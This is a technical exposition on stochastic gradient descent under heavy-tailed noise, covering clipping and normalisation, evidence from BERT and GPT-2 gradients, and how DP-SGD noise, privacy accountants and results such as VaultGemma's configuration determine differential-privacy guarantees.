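No preset step size avoids this, because any positive number times infinity is infinite. Starting at the minimum doesn't help, and neither does choosing η with full knowledge of σ and p. The argument fails only if the step size depends on the gradient just observed, because the step size can then shrink when the gradient is large.

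The example rules out convergence in mean square. The loss here is half the squared distance, so the expected loss cannot converge either. But an expected value can be infinite even when most runs end near the minimum. Suppose SGD takes one step from x = 0 with η = 0.01 and the Pareto noise above. Half of all runs end within 0.016 of the minimum, and only one in a thousand ends more than 1 away. The expected squared distance is infinite only because very rare runs end extremely far away. Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan (2026), in *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, call the example "fairly artificial" and say it is wrong to conclude that SGD is useless here.

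### Averages of heavy-tailed noise

The same loss also shows SGD succeeding. With steps of 1/t, SGD averages the noise, as before, and converges if the average approaches zero.

How quickly the average shrinks is easiest to calculate for stable distributions, whose shape does not change when independent draws are added together. The normal distribution is one of them. Wang, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence Rates of Stochastic Gradient Descent under Infinite Noise Variance*, explain that sums of Pareto draws also approach a stable distribution. If the distribution is symmetric and has index α, the sum of t draws behaves like t^(1/α) times a single draw. Dividing by t gives

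average of t draws = t^(1/α − 1) × one draw, in distribution

The normal distribution has α = 2, so its averages shrink like t^(−1/2), and making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many steps. With α = 1.5, the variance is infinite and the average shrinks like t^(−1/3), so the same reduction takes 1,000 times as many steps. SGD converges more slowly but still reaches the minimum, even though the expected squared error is infinite at every step.

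At α = 1 the stable distribution is the Cauchy distribution, and the factor t^(1/α − 1) equals 1. The average of a million Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw. With Cauchy noise at standard scale, SGD therefore has a 6 percent chance of being more than 10 away from the minimum, whether it has taken one step or a million. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but has no mean, because its positive and negative halves each contribute an infinite amount, so the additive noise model, which requires zero-mean noise, does not apply.

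"Unbounded noise" can therefore mean noise with a variance that grows over time, an infinite variance, or no mean, and the results differ greatly. The table compares the three cases on the loss x²/2 with step size 1/t.

| Noise at step t | Expected squared error | Typical error | Steps needed for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 1/t | Shrinks like t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
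| Normal, variance √t | About 0.67/√t | Shrinks like t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| Normal, variance t | About 1/2 | Does not shrink | No number is enough |
| Stable, index 1.5 | Infinite | Shrinks like t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| Cauchy | Infinite | Does not shrink | No number is enough |

SGD performs better under infinite-variance noise with tail index 1.5 than under noise whose variance is finite but grows like √t. It would appear to perform worse under the infinite-variance noise if we measured performance by expected squared error.

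Step sizes matter more when the noise is heavy-tailed, because a single draw can undo a lot of progress. With the Pareto noise, the draw at step t moves x by more than 1 with probability ηₜ^1.5. For steps of 1/t, these probabilities add up to about 2.6 over an infinite run, so the jumps eventually stop. For steps of 1/√t, the sum grows without bound, and a run of a million steps contains about 120 such jumps on average. The jumps become rarer with time, so x is near the minimum at most late steps, but it never settles there. Wang and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Venkat Anantharam and Vivek Borkar, which says that SGD cannot settle permanently if the steps shrink more slowly than t^(−1/p), although the expected p-th power of its distance from the minimum can still go to zero.

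Results on infinite variance are much older than the counterexample. According to Wang and colleagues, Krasulina proved in 1969 that the one-parameter method of Robbins and Monro can converge without a finite variance. Wang and colleagues extended this result to strongly convex losses with many parameters, but their theorem requires an unusual condition on the curvature. Fatkhullin and colleagues note that the two-parameter quadratic 0.02x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 50.02x₂² violates this condition for every p up to 1.8.

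### A different measure of the error

Fatkhullin and colleagues proved that unmodified SGD converges at the best possible rate on convex losses if the parameters stay in a bounded region. Whenever a step leaves the region, the trainer moves x back to the nearest point inside it. If the region in the counterexample runs from −10 to 10, the loss cannot exceed 50, so its expected value is finite.

The usual proof for convex losses follows the squared distance to the minimum x*:

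‖xₜ₊₁ − x*‖² = ‖xₜ − x*‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, xₜ − x*⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖²

The expected value of the last term is infinite under heavy-tailed noise. Fatkhullin and colleagues follow the p-th power of the distance instead, which satisfies a similar inequality:

‖xₜ₊₁ − x*‖^p ≤ ‖xₜ − x*‖^p − pη⟨gₜ, xₜ − x*⟩/‖xₜ − x*‖^(2−p) + 2^(2−p)·η^p‖gₜ‖^p

The middle term is still proportional to the gradient estimate, so zero-mean noise averages out of it, leaving the progress from the true gradient. The last term now contains only the p-th power of the estimate's length. Fatkhullin and colleagues assume that E‖g‖^p ≤ G^p everywhere in the region, so the expected value of this power is finite.

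With steps proportional to t^(−1/p), the average of the points that SGD visits has an expected error of order 1/T^(1−1/p), apart from a logarithmic factor. A constant step chosen for the length of the run removes that factor. For p = 1.5 the rate is T^(−1/3), so reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many steps. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin proved in 1983 that no method based on such gradients can guarantee a better order. A trainer who doesn't know p can use steps of 1/√t, but for p = 1.5 the rate is then only T^(−1/4), and the same reduction takes 10,000 times as many steps.

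For strongly convex losses, the classic step sizes 2/(μt) give the optimal convergence rate for every p. The expected p-th power of the distance to the minimum is at most a constant times 1/T^(p−1), so for p = 1.5 the typical distance shrinks like T^(−1/3), as in the averaging example. This rate matches a lower bound from Zhang and colleagues' 2019 paper, which also contains the counterexample.

The guarantee for the loss itself uses an unfamiliar measure. Instead of the expected error E[F(x) − F*], Fatkhullin and colleagues limit

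E[(F(x) − F*)^(p/2)]

On the loss x²/2, the error is half the squared distance from the minimum, so raising it to the power p/2 gives a multiple of |x|^p. The expected value of |x|^p is finite when the noise has a finite p-th moment.

The new measure gives less weight to rare, very large errors. With p = 1.5 the power is 0.75, so an error of 10,000 counts as only 1,000. The measure still limits how often large errors occur. Suppose the expected value of the error to the power 0.75 is 0.001. Then at most 0.6 percent of runs can have an error above 0.1, because 0.1^0.75 is about 0.18 and more frequent errors of that size would push the average above 0.001. As the measure goes to zero, so does the probability of exceeding any fixed error, although the expected loss can remain infinite.

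These theorems left a gap because they assume a bound on the p-th moment of the whole gradient estimate, not just of its noise. On a strongly convex loss, the true gradient grows with distance from the minimum, so this assumption can hold only in a bounded region, which excludes x²/2 on the whole line. In February 2026, Yu, Tao and colleagues still wrote in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* that SGD "is known to diverge" under heavy-tailed noise. They saw no contradiction with the new theorems because those theorems rely on this stronger assumption.

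Liu (2026), in *In-Expectation Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, closed the gap in June. The result needs neither a bounded region nor a limit on the true gradient, only a finite p-th moment of the noise. The proof changes the order of the usual steps. A standard proof takes the expected value of the inequality for each step and then adds up the results, so the infinite E‖ξ‖² appears immediately. Liu first adds up the inequalities along a single run, where every number is finite. For a convex loss and a suitable constant step, this gives, up to constant factors,

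η·Σ(F(xₜ₊₁) − F*) ≤ ‖x₁ − x*‖² + η²·Σ‖ξₜ‖² + η·Σ⟨ξₜ, x* − xₜ⟩

Liu then raises both sides to the power p/2. Since this power is at most 1, the power of a sum is no larger than the sum of the powers, and each ‖ξₜ‖² becomes ‖ξₜ‖^p. Liu takes expected values only after this step, so each noise term contributes at most σ^p. The terms in the last sum can be positive or negative and partly cancel, and Liu handles them with a separate inequality.

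For convex losses, the error again shrinks like 1/T^(1−1/p) when measured by its p/2-th power. With suitable step sizes, this holds for both the last point and the average. A similar argument works for smooth nonconvex losses, with the average squared gradient in place of the error. SGD also converges with step sizes proportional to 1/√t, which can be set without knowing p, provided that p is above 4/3. Part of the error bound for these step sizes shrinks like 1/T^(3/2 − 2/p), which is only T^(−1/6) for p = 1.5 and stops shrinking at p = 4/3.

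Liu believes that p/2 is in general the largest power that allows such a guarantee. However, if the true gradient is bounded, the ordinary measure, the expected average squared gradient, also converges, even for nonconvex losses. The counterexample does not contradict this, because the slope of x²/2 is unbounded.

Yamada and colleagues instead change the smoothness assumption, requiring the gradient to change by at most L‖x − y‖^ν between points x and y, for some ν below 1. The damage term then contains ‖g‖^(1+ν) in place of ‖g‖², and its expected value is finite if 1 + ν is at most p. The approach also works for SGD with momentum, where each step follows a running average of recent gradients. But the assumption excludes ordinary quadratics on an unbounded domain, because their gradients change in proportion to distance.

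### What unmodified SGD still loses

On smooth nonconvex losses, SGD is slower than the best methods. To bring the gradient down to length ε, it needs on the order of 1/ε^(2p/(p−1)) noisy gradients. With clipping or normalisation, the exponent is 2 + p/(p−1). For p = 1.5 the two exponents are

2 × 1.5/0.5 = 6 and 2 + 1.5/0.5 = 5

Making the gradient ten times smaller therefore takes a million times as many gradients with plain SGD and 100,000 times as many with a modified method. At p = 2 both exponents equal 4, the usual value for finite variance. The gap widens as the tails get heavier, and at p = 1.2 the exponent is 12 for plain SGD and 8 for the modified method.

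Zhang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the smaller exponent. When Liu's paper appeared, it was still possible that a better analysis of SGD would close the gap. Fatkhullin and colleagues ruled this out in September 2026 for every preset schedule of step sizes that never increase.

The construction starts SGD at a global minimum, at the edge of a flat plain. On one side the loss rises to a hill, then falls along a gentle slope. The noise is almost always zero, but occasionally it is large enough to carry SGD over the hill. The slope is too long for SGD to cross in the remaining steps, so the gradient never shrinks. A finite p-th moment allows a jump of size J with a probability of up to about (σ/J)^p, so a smaller p permits longer jumps at the same probability.

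Smaller steps would shorten the jumps, but they make too little progress on other losses that have a long, steady descent. Since the trainer must fix the step sizes in advance, every schedule does badly on at least one of the two kinds of loss.

Heavy tails also make it harder to guard against rare, large errors. In the averaging example, the error after t steps is t^(−1/3) times a single draw. More steps shrink the error's scale but don't change the shape of its distribution, so in the tail, an error ten times larger is only about 30 times rarer. With normal noise, it would be far rarer.

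Let δ be the probability that a run fails to reach the target. For nonconvex losses, the number of gradients that SGD needs contains a factor of at least δ^(−1/(p−1)), which is 1/δ² for p = 1.5. Reducing δ from 10 to 1 percent multiplies this factor by 100. The number of gradients needed may grow even faster, because the best upper bound that Fatkhullin and colleagues prove grows like 1/δ⁴ for p = 1.5. With normalised gradients averaged over mini-batches, the number grows only like a power of ln(1/δ), and the same reduction in δ doubles the logarithm.

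A similar difference exists for convex losses. *On the Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped Gradient Methods* (Liu, 2026) proves an error bound for clipped SGD proportional to (ln(1/δ))^(1−1/p). For p = 1.5, lowering δ from 10 to 0.1 percent raises this bound by about 44 percent, while Fatkhullin and colleagues' lower bound for plain SGD grows about 20-fold.

### How clipping and normalisation help

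Clipping makes the variance finite, since no clipped gradient can be longer than the threshold C. The p-th moment gives a sharper limit. If ĝ is the clipped gradient,

‖ĝ‖² = ‖ĝ‖^p · ‖ĝ‖^(2−p) ≤ ‖g‖^p · C^(2−p)

The expected squared length is therefore at most G^p·C^(2−p), where G^p limits the p-th moment of the original gradient estimate.

Clipping biases the gradient estimate. Suppose the true gradient is 1, but the estimate is 0 in 99 percent of cases and 100 in the other 1 percent. Clipping at 10 reduces the variance from 99 to about 1, but also reduces the average from 1 to 0.1. SGD still moves in the right direction, but at a tenth of the intended speed. In other cases the bias can also change the direction, because large gradients often point a different way from small ones.

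Zhang and colleagues prove that the length of the bias is at most G^p/C^(p−1), where C is the clipping threshold. With p = 1.5 and G = 1, the expected squared length of the clipped gradient is at most √C and the bias is at most 1/√C, so a higher threshold reduces the bias but lets through more noise. Raising C from 100 to 10,000, for example, raises the first bound from 10 to 100 and lowers the second from 0.1 to 0.01.

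The best threshold therefore rises during training. Early on, a rough direction is enough, and the noise does more harm than the bias. Later, the bias would stop SGD from reaching a more accurate solution. For nonconvex losses, theorists typically let C grow like t^(1/(3p−2)), which is t^0.4 for p = 1.5. With the right threshold and step size, clipped SGD reaches the optimal exponent of 5 at this p. But the trainer has to tune the threshold as well as the step size, and the theoretical choice of threshold depends on p, which is hard to estimate. Clipping in private training serves a different purpose, and the gradient noise there always has a finite variance.

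Normalisation goes further than clipping and rescales every gradient to the same length, so large and small gradients move the parameters equally far. Like clipping, this can bias the gradient estimate. If the estimate is −1 with probability 0.75 and 5 with probability 0.25, its average is 0.5. After each estimate is rescaled to length 1, the average is −0.5, and SGD moves the wrong way on average. Normalised methods therefore average the gradients first, over a mini-batch or with momentum, and then rescale the result.

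Fatkhullin and colleagues compared clipped and plain SGD on a strongly convex problem with ten parameters and Pareto noise, running each method 200 times for 1,000 steps. Clipping made the results vary less from run to run at every noise level. At a tail index of 1.6, clipped SGD could overtake plain SGD after about 400 steps. At an index of 1.2, where the tails were heaviest, plain SGD could do significantly better. They suggest that the clipped steps were too small, because they had set the threshold at step t to t^0.2 without tuning and it reached only about 4 by the end of the run. Clipping gives better worst-case guarantees, but clipped SGD can do worse than plain SGD if the threshold is badly chosen.

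### Are real gradients heavy-tailed?

Plain SGD worked well for image classifiers but poorly for BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. Engineers trained BERT with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. To find out whether gradient noise could explain the difference, Zhang and colleagues measured it in BERT and in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They kept each model at its initial parameters, computed gradients for many mini-batches, and recorded how far each one was from the true gradient.

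The distances for ResNet-50 clustered around a typical value, while those for BERT had a long tail. The estimated variance for ResNet-50 stabilized as the sample grew. For BERT it had not stabilized even when the sample size approached ten million, which is how Pareto noise with infinite variance would behave. But BERT's noise became more concentrated during training, while ResNet-50's stayed about the same.

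Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the heavy tails came from the model or the data. BERT's noise remained heavy-tailed when they replaced the text with random Gaussian input. They then removed the attention modules, which let the model relate words to one another, leaving a network similar to ResNet. Its noise was heavy-tailed on Wikipedia text but close to Gaussian on Gaussian input, so either attention or text was enough to produce heavy tails.

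Researchers disagree about how to measure the tails. Umut Şimşekli and colleagues had reported heavy-tailed noise in image networks earlier in 2019, treating the deviation in each coordinate as a separate number. Zhang and colleagues measured the length of the whole noise vector and found that the noise in the same example was well concentrated. The two methods can give different results because a pool of coordinates with very different noise levels can look heavy-tailed even if the noise in each is Gaussian.

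Heavy tails also explain only part of Adam's advantage over SGD. Clipping the whole gradient made SGD faster on BERT but left a large gap between SGD and Adam. Zhang and colleagues closed the gap with a method that clips each coordinate separately and adapts the thresholds during training. On a 12-layer BERT, this method predicted 67.2 percent of hidden words correctly, compared with 66.4 percent for Adam.

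Sampling noise from a finite training set cannot have infinite variance, since there are only finitely many possible mini-batches at any setting of the parameters. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true variance may be finite but argue that it can still be too large to be useful. In the Pareto example, if no draw could exceed a million, the variance would be about 3,000, although a typical draw is smaller than 2. A finite-variance theorem would apply, but the p-th moment describes a run of ordinary length better, because the theorem's bound would mostly reflect draws that such a run does not include.

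More recent evidence also points to language. Yu and colleagues report that heavy-tailed noise is common in language modelling and link it to Zipf's law, the pattern by which a few words are very frequent and most are rare. They propose a condition for each coordinate i of the gradient:

E|ξᵢ|^p ≤ σ₀ᵢ^p + σ₁ᵢ^p·|∇ᵢF(x)|^p

The second term lets the noise grow with the slope, much like the growth condition for finite variance. Yu and colleagues show that a constant limit on the p-th moment can fail even in linear regression, as a constant limit on the variance does. In their training runs with the language model GPT-2, the noise was consistent with the new condition.

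GPT-2 is small by current standards, so the direct measurements do not settle how heavy the tails are in today's largest models. The choice of optimiser offers indirect evidence. Developers have trained some recent large language models with variants of Muon, which applies a matrix version of the sign function to its updates. SignSGD, the simplest method of this family, uses only the sign of an averaged gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount, so one enormous gradient cannot cause an enormous step. Yu and colleagues prove that SignSGD and Muon reach the optimal exponent for nonconvex losses under their noise condition. They also note that sign-based methods have their clearest advantage over AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, in language models. The advantage is smaller in image tasks, where the noise is usually more concentrated. This fits the heavy-tail explanation, but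 sign-based methods differ from AdamW in other ways that could also matter.

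## How much noise does a privacy guarantee require?

The trainer chooses the distribution and strength of privacy noise, whereas sampling noise depends on the data and the model. The strength needed depends on how far one example can move a gradient, how much of the data each step uses, how many steps training takes, and the privacy budget. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) presented the standard algorithm, DP-SGD, and a formula for the noise.

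### One step of DP-SGD

Before training, the trainer fixes an expected batch size B, a clipping threshold C and a noise multiplier σ. (From here on, σ no longer stands for a bound on the variance.) Each step then goes as follows:

1. Put each of the n examples in the batch independently with probability q = B/n.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch and clip it to length C.
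3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by B and take an SGD step with the result.

In the earlier clipping example, with C = 5 and x = 10, the four clipped gradients are 5, 5, 4 and 3. If all four examples are in the batch, the sum is 17. With σ = 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, so a typical draw might be −7. The noisy average is then (17 − 7)/4 = 2.5, and a step size of 0.1 moves x from 10 to 9.75, whereas plain gradient descent moves it to 9.4.

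Clipping each example's gradient separately limits its effect on the batch average to C/B, so privacy needs much less noise than if only the average were clipped. Engineers who clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy usually clip the average. One extreme example could then still reverse the average's direction, so the noise would have to be about as large as C.

### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a sum is the farthest it can move when one privacy unit joins or leaves the data. Clipping limits the vector each example adds to length C, so the sensitivity is C. Some definitions of DP instead compare data sets in which one example replaces another. The old and new gradients could then point in opposite directions, which makes the sensitivity 2C. As Ertan and van Dijk (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, this doubles the noise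 needed. Two reported values of ε are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

Without clipping, the sensitivity is usually infinite. In a linear model with one parameter x, an example with φ = 1 has the gradient x − y. At x = 0, an example with y = −1,000 has a gradient of 1,000, and one with y = −1,000,000 has a gradient of 1,000,000. DP must hold for every possible example, including those nobody has collected, so no finite amount of noise is enough.

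Clipping is unnecessary if something else limits the gradients. In *Noise is All You Need*, Avdiukhin, Dinitz and colleagues (2024) use the fact that a smooth loss can be steep only where it is far above its minimum. If the loss starts at a moderate level and training does not raise it much, the true gradient stays below a known length. They also assume that single-example gradients are rarely far from the true one. Under these conditions, clipping at a suitable threshold would almost never change a gradient, so they leave it out. Their guarantee depends on assumptions about the loss and the data that a trainer may be unable to check, whereas clipping works for any data.

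### From one step to a whole training run

Suppose that one person's clipped gradient has length exactly C, and that an observer knows everyone else's. The observer can subtract the known gradients from the noisy sum. Only the direction of the person's own gradient then matters, since the noise in all other directions is the same either way. Measured along this direction in units of C, the result is a number y from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Its mean is 1 if the person took part and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities is called the privacy loss:

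privacy loss = (y − ½)/σ²

If the person took part, the privacy loss has mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. An (ε, δ) guarantee requires, roughly, that it exceeds ε with probability at most δ. For a single step and an ε below 1, a standard result says that

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε

is enough. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 9.7.

Training takes many steps, and their privacy losses add up. After T steps, the total loss has mean T/(2σ²) and standard deviation √T/σ. Multiplying σ by √T brings both back to their values for a single step. For 10,000 steps, the noise multiplier σ would have to rise from 9.7 to 970.

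Random batches reduce this number, because the observer doesn't know which steps used the person's data. Let P₀ be the probability of some outcome when the example is not in the batch, and P₁ the probability when it is. If a step guarantees that P₁ ≤ e^ε·P₀ + δ, the overall probability satisfies

(1 − q)P₀ + qP₁ ≤ [1 + q(e^ε − 1)]·P₀ + qδ

With q = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, the factor in front of P₀ is 1.0065, so the step's ε falls from 0.5 to about 0.0065. For small ε, using a random 1 percent of the data reduces the privacy loss roughly a hundredfold.

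Abadi and colleagues combined the two effects in one theorem. There are constants c and c₁ such that DP-SGD is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

σ ≥ c·q·√(T·ln(1/δ))/ε, provided that ε < c₁·q²·T

Halving ε doubles the noise multiplier σ, and so does taking four times as many steps. Changing δ has a much weaker effect. Lowering it from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises σ by about 41 percent.

Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 0.01, T = 10,000, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, for which ε is about 1.26, corresponding to c ≈ 1.5. Since q√T = 1 here, 10,000 steps on random batches need about as much noise as one step on the full data set. The best earlier method of adding up the privacy losses gave an ε of 9.34 for the same training run.

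The batch size disappears when the formula is applied to the averaged gradient. The noise in each coordinate of the average has standard deviation σC/B, and inserting the smallest permitted σ gives

σC/B = c·C·√(T·ln(1/δ))/(n·ε)

A larger batch requires a larger σ, but dividing the noise by the batch size B cancels the increase. At a fixed number of steps, only more data, a lower clipping threshold or a weaker guarantee reduces this noise. Its total variance is d times the square of this expression, and putting that variance into a convergence theorem gives the accuracy lost to the guarantee.

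The formula is still common in theoretical work, including *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* by Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026). They also point out that the formula doesn't account for tuning. Trainers usually try several step sizes and thresholds, and every trial on the private data uses up some of the privacy budget.

### Privacy accountants

In practice, trainers don't rely on the unknown constants c and c₁. They use a privacy accountant, a program that calculates ε numerically from q, σ, T and δ. The one by Abadi and colleagues is called the moments accountant. For each step and a range of numbers λ, it computes the logarithm of

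E[exp(λ × privacy loss)]

These logarithms add up over the steps to a total A(λ). By Markov's inequality, the total privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most exp(A(λ) − λε). The accountant computes this bound for different values of λ and takes the smallest as δ.

Newer accountants track the whole distribution of the privacy loss, which gives tighter bounds on ε. In the example with σ = 4, treating the total loss as normally distributed lowers ε from 1.26 to about 0.94. The training run and its noise are unchanged, so the model is exactly as private as before.

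### A published configuration

Google's language model VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters, shows what these numbers look like at scale. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the team trained it with DP-SGD from the beginning and used these settings:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens, in sequences of 1,024 |
| Steps T | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size B | 517,989 sequences |
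| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Privacy budget | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The data contain about 12.7 billion sequences, so q is about 0.00004 and a typical sequence enters about four batches during the run. The product q²T is about 0.00017, which puts ε = 2 far outside the range where the formula by Abadi and colleagues holds. With c = 1.5, the formula would give a noise multiplier of 0.046, about 13 times too small.

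With σ = 0.046, a clipped gradient of length C would be about 22 times the standard deviation of the noise. Noise alone practically never reaches that level, even in 100,000 steps, so the observer would recognise the sequence the first time it appeared in a batch. With σ = 0.614, the same gradient is only 1.6 times the standard deviation, and noise alone produces larger values in thousands of steps that don't include the sequence. Subsampling can hide which steps used an example only if each step is noisy enough on its own.

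The noise still has little effect on the average. Its standard deviation in each coordinate is C times the noise-batch ratio, which is 0.614/517,989, or about 1.2 millionths. Over a billion coordinates, the noise vector is about 0.04·C long. A ratio this low requires a very large batch, which the team processed on 2,048 chips.

The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Some documents appeared in the training mixture up to seven times, and long documents can span several sequences. Information that appears in seven sequences has a weaker guarantee, with an ε of up to 14 and a larger δ. Protecting everything that one user has written would require a different privacy unit.

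### Poisson sampling and shuffling

Drawing each example independently, as in the first step of DP-SGD, is called Poisson sampling. It simplifies the analysis because the steps don't depend on one another, but the batches vary in size, and fetching random examples is slow if the data do not fit in memory. Most implementations instead shuffle the data and cut them into batches of equal size. According to Ertan and van Dijk, most of these implementations still report the ε that Poisson sampling would give.

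Shuffling and Poisson sampling do not protect privacy equally well. In an epoch, or pass over the data, with M batches, shuffling puts every example in exactly one batch. Under Poisson sampling with q = 1/M, an example appears once on average but has a 37 percent chance of not appearing at all. Ertan and van Dijk cite Lynn Chua and colleagues, who found weaker provable guarantees for shuffling. An ε calculated for Poisson sampling can therefore make a shuffled training run look more private than it is.

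As a compromise, the VaultGemma team drew batches by Poisson sampling, then brought them to a fixed size by padding small ones with empty entries and trimming large ones. The empty entries made up less than 2 percent of the batch size, and the team allowed for this change in its privacy accounting.

### A lower limit on the noise multiplier

A privacy accountant takes a noise multiplier and calculates how private the training is. Ertan and van Dijk asked instead how small the multiplier can be before strong privacy becomes impossible.

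They measure privacy by the two error rates of an observer who guesses whether an example was in the data. Plot the false alarm rate on one axis and the miss rate on the other. An observer who guesses at random, without looking at the output, ends up on the straight line where the two rates add up to 1. The best possible observer does better, and the corresponding curve runs below the line. The separation κ is the greatest distance between the curve and the line, so the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is

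1 − √2·κ

With perfect privacy κ is 0. Its upper limit is 1/√2, or about 0.71, where the observer makes no mistakes.

For one shuffled epoch with M updates, Ertan and van Dijk proved that at least one of these two statements is true:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or κ ≥ (1/√8)·(1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

With M = 1,000, either σ is at least 0.27 or κ is at least 0.32. In the latter case the two error rates add up to at most 0.55.

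In the test used in the proof, the observer subtracts everything known and rescales the result, which leaves M numbers, one for each update. These are all standard normal noise if the example was absent, but one of them has a mean of 1/σ if it was present. The observer concludes that the example was present if any of the numbers exceeds 1/σ. The largest of M standard normal draws is at most √(2 ln M) on average, so when 1/σ is above this level, noise alone rarely leads to that conclusion. When the example was present, the number with the raised mean exceeds 1/σ half the time.

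For M = 1,000 and σ = 0.27, this test has a false alarm rate of about 10 percent and a miss rate of about 45 percent. DP with a given ε limits how low these two rates can jointly be, so ε must be at least about 1.7.

More data barely lowers the threshold for σ, because the threshold depends on the square root of a logarithm. It is about 0.24 for 5,000 updates and 0.17 for 23 million. Poisson sampling has the same threshold, but its bound on κ is smaller by a factor of about 0.63, which gives 0.20 for M = 1,000.

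Reaching the threshold is necessary for strong privacy but far from sufficient. Ertan and van Dijk ran a privacy accountant for shuffled batches on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs. With batches of 128 and σ at the threshold of 0.29, ε was at least 19.5 after one epoch and at least 219 after 25, both too large to be a meaningful guarantee.

They also measured test accuracy at the threshold, using the image classifier ResNet-18 and a text classifier with 136 million parameters on the news collection AG News. The table gives their results for shuffled batches after 25 epochs.

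| Data | Batch size | σ | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |
| AG News | 128 | 0.27 | 91.4% | 82.6% |
| AG News | 512 | 0.30 | 90.2% | 82.7% |

On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the noise cut the model's accuracy by almost half and still left ε above 200. Larger batches made the drop in accuracy smaller because they spread the noise over more examples. With batches of 4,096, however, each epoch had only 12 steps, and even the model trained without noise learned poorly.

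These experiments probably exaggerate how much privacy reduces accuracy. Ertan and van Dijk chose the optimiser settings for training without noise and reused them with noise, adjusting only the clipping threshold. The AG News model with batches of 128 was 74.7 percent accurate after one epoch, 53.9 percent after ten and 82.6 percent after 25, which suggests that training was unstable. The comparison also does not separate the effect of noise from that of clipping.

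The theorem does not rule out strong guarantees for large models either. VaultGemma's data fill about 24,500 batches, which gives a threshold of 0.22 for one epoch. The team used 0.614 and obtained an ε of 2.

Ertan and van Dijk stress that the limit comes from the observer assumed in the definition of DP, not from DP-SGD itself. This observer sees every noisy update and knows the sum of all the other clipped gradients in every batch, which is much more than a person who downloads a finished model knows. The theorem also assumes that the example's gradient reaches the clipping threshold.

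### Releasing only the final model

If the trainer publishes only the final parameters, an observer cannot examine individual updates, and later steps may obscure information from earlier ones. Standard privacy accounting methods do not include this possible effect, so their ε grows for as long as training continues.

In 2022, Altschuler and Talwar proved in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the growth stops for some convex losses. They assume that the loss is smooth, that no example's gradient is longer than G, and that the trainer keeps the parameters in a convex region of diameter D by moving them back after any step that leaves it. If s is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient, then up to a constant factor

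ε ≈ (G/(n·s))·√(min{T, nD/(ηG)}·ln(1/δ))

For short runs, this is the formula by Abadi and colleagues in different notation. After about nD/(ηG) steps, the formula no longer depends on T, so further training does not increase the privacy loss. Altschuler and Talwar also proved that no analysis could lower the result by more than a constant factor.

This number of steps comes from comparing two training runs that use the same random draws on data sets differing in one example. A step pushes the runs apart only if that example is in the batch, which happens with probability B/n. Each push is at most about ηG/B, so the runs drift apart by at most about ηG/n per step on average. They therefore need at least about nD/(ηG) steps to reach opposite ends of the region.

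On a smooth convex loss, a gradient step that is not too large never moves two points further apart. The example's effect from early in training is a displacement of at most D. Later steps therefore do not enlarge it, and each adds fresh noise that helps to hide it.

The benefit can take a long time to appear. With 60,000 examples, a step size of 0.1 and G = D = 1, the growth stops only after about 600,000 steps, or 6,000 epochs at 100 steps per epoch. A run of 10,000 steps, as in the example by Abadi and colleagues, is too short to benefit.

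Strong convexity shortens the waiting time because each step then brings the two runs closer together. Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, proved such a bound for smooth, strongly convex losses. Altschuler and Talwar obtained the same result by a different method, with a waiting time that grows only logarithmically in n.

Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Without convexity, a tiny difference between two runs near a ridge in the loss can send them to different minima, and convexity appeared essential to Altschuler and Talwar. But Asoodeh and Diaz (2023) proved a bound without it in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, again for parameters confined to a bounded region. In *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, Chien and Li (2024) relaxed the smoothness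 condition as well, to one similar to the condition Yamada and colleagues used for heavy-tailed noise.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an explicit formula for smooth nonconvex losses in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*. It shows how much weaker the guarantee becomes without convexity:

| Analysis | Loss | Region | Privacy loss stops growing after about |
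|---|---|---|---|
| Abadi and colleagues | Any, with clipping | Unbounded | Never |
| Altschuler and Talwar | Convex, smooth, gradients up to G | Diameter D | nD/(ηG) steps |
| Liang and colleagues | Smooth, with clipping | Diameter D | (1 + ηL)²·nBD²/(η²C²) steps |

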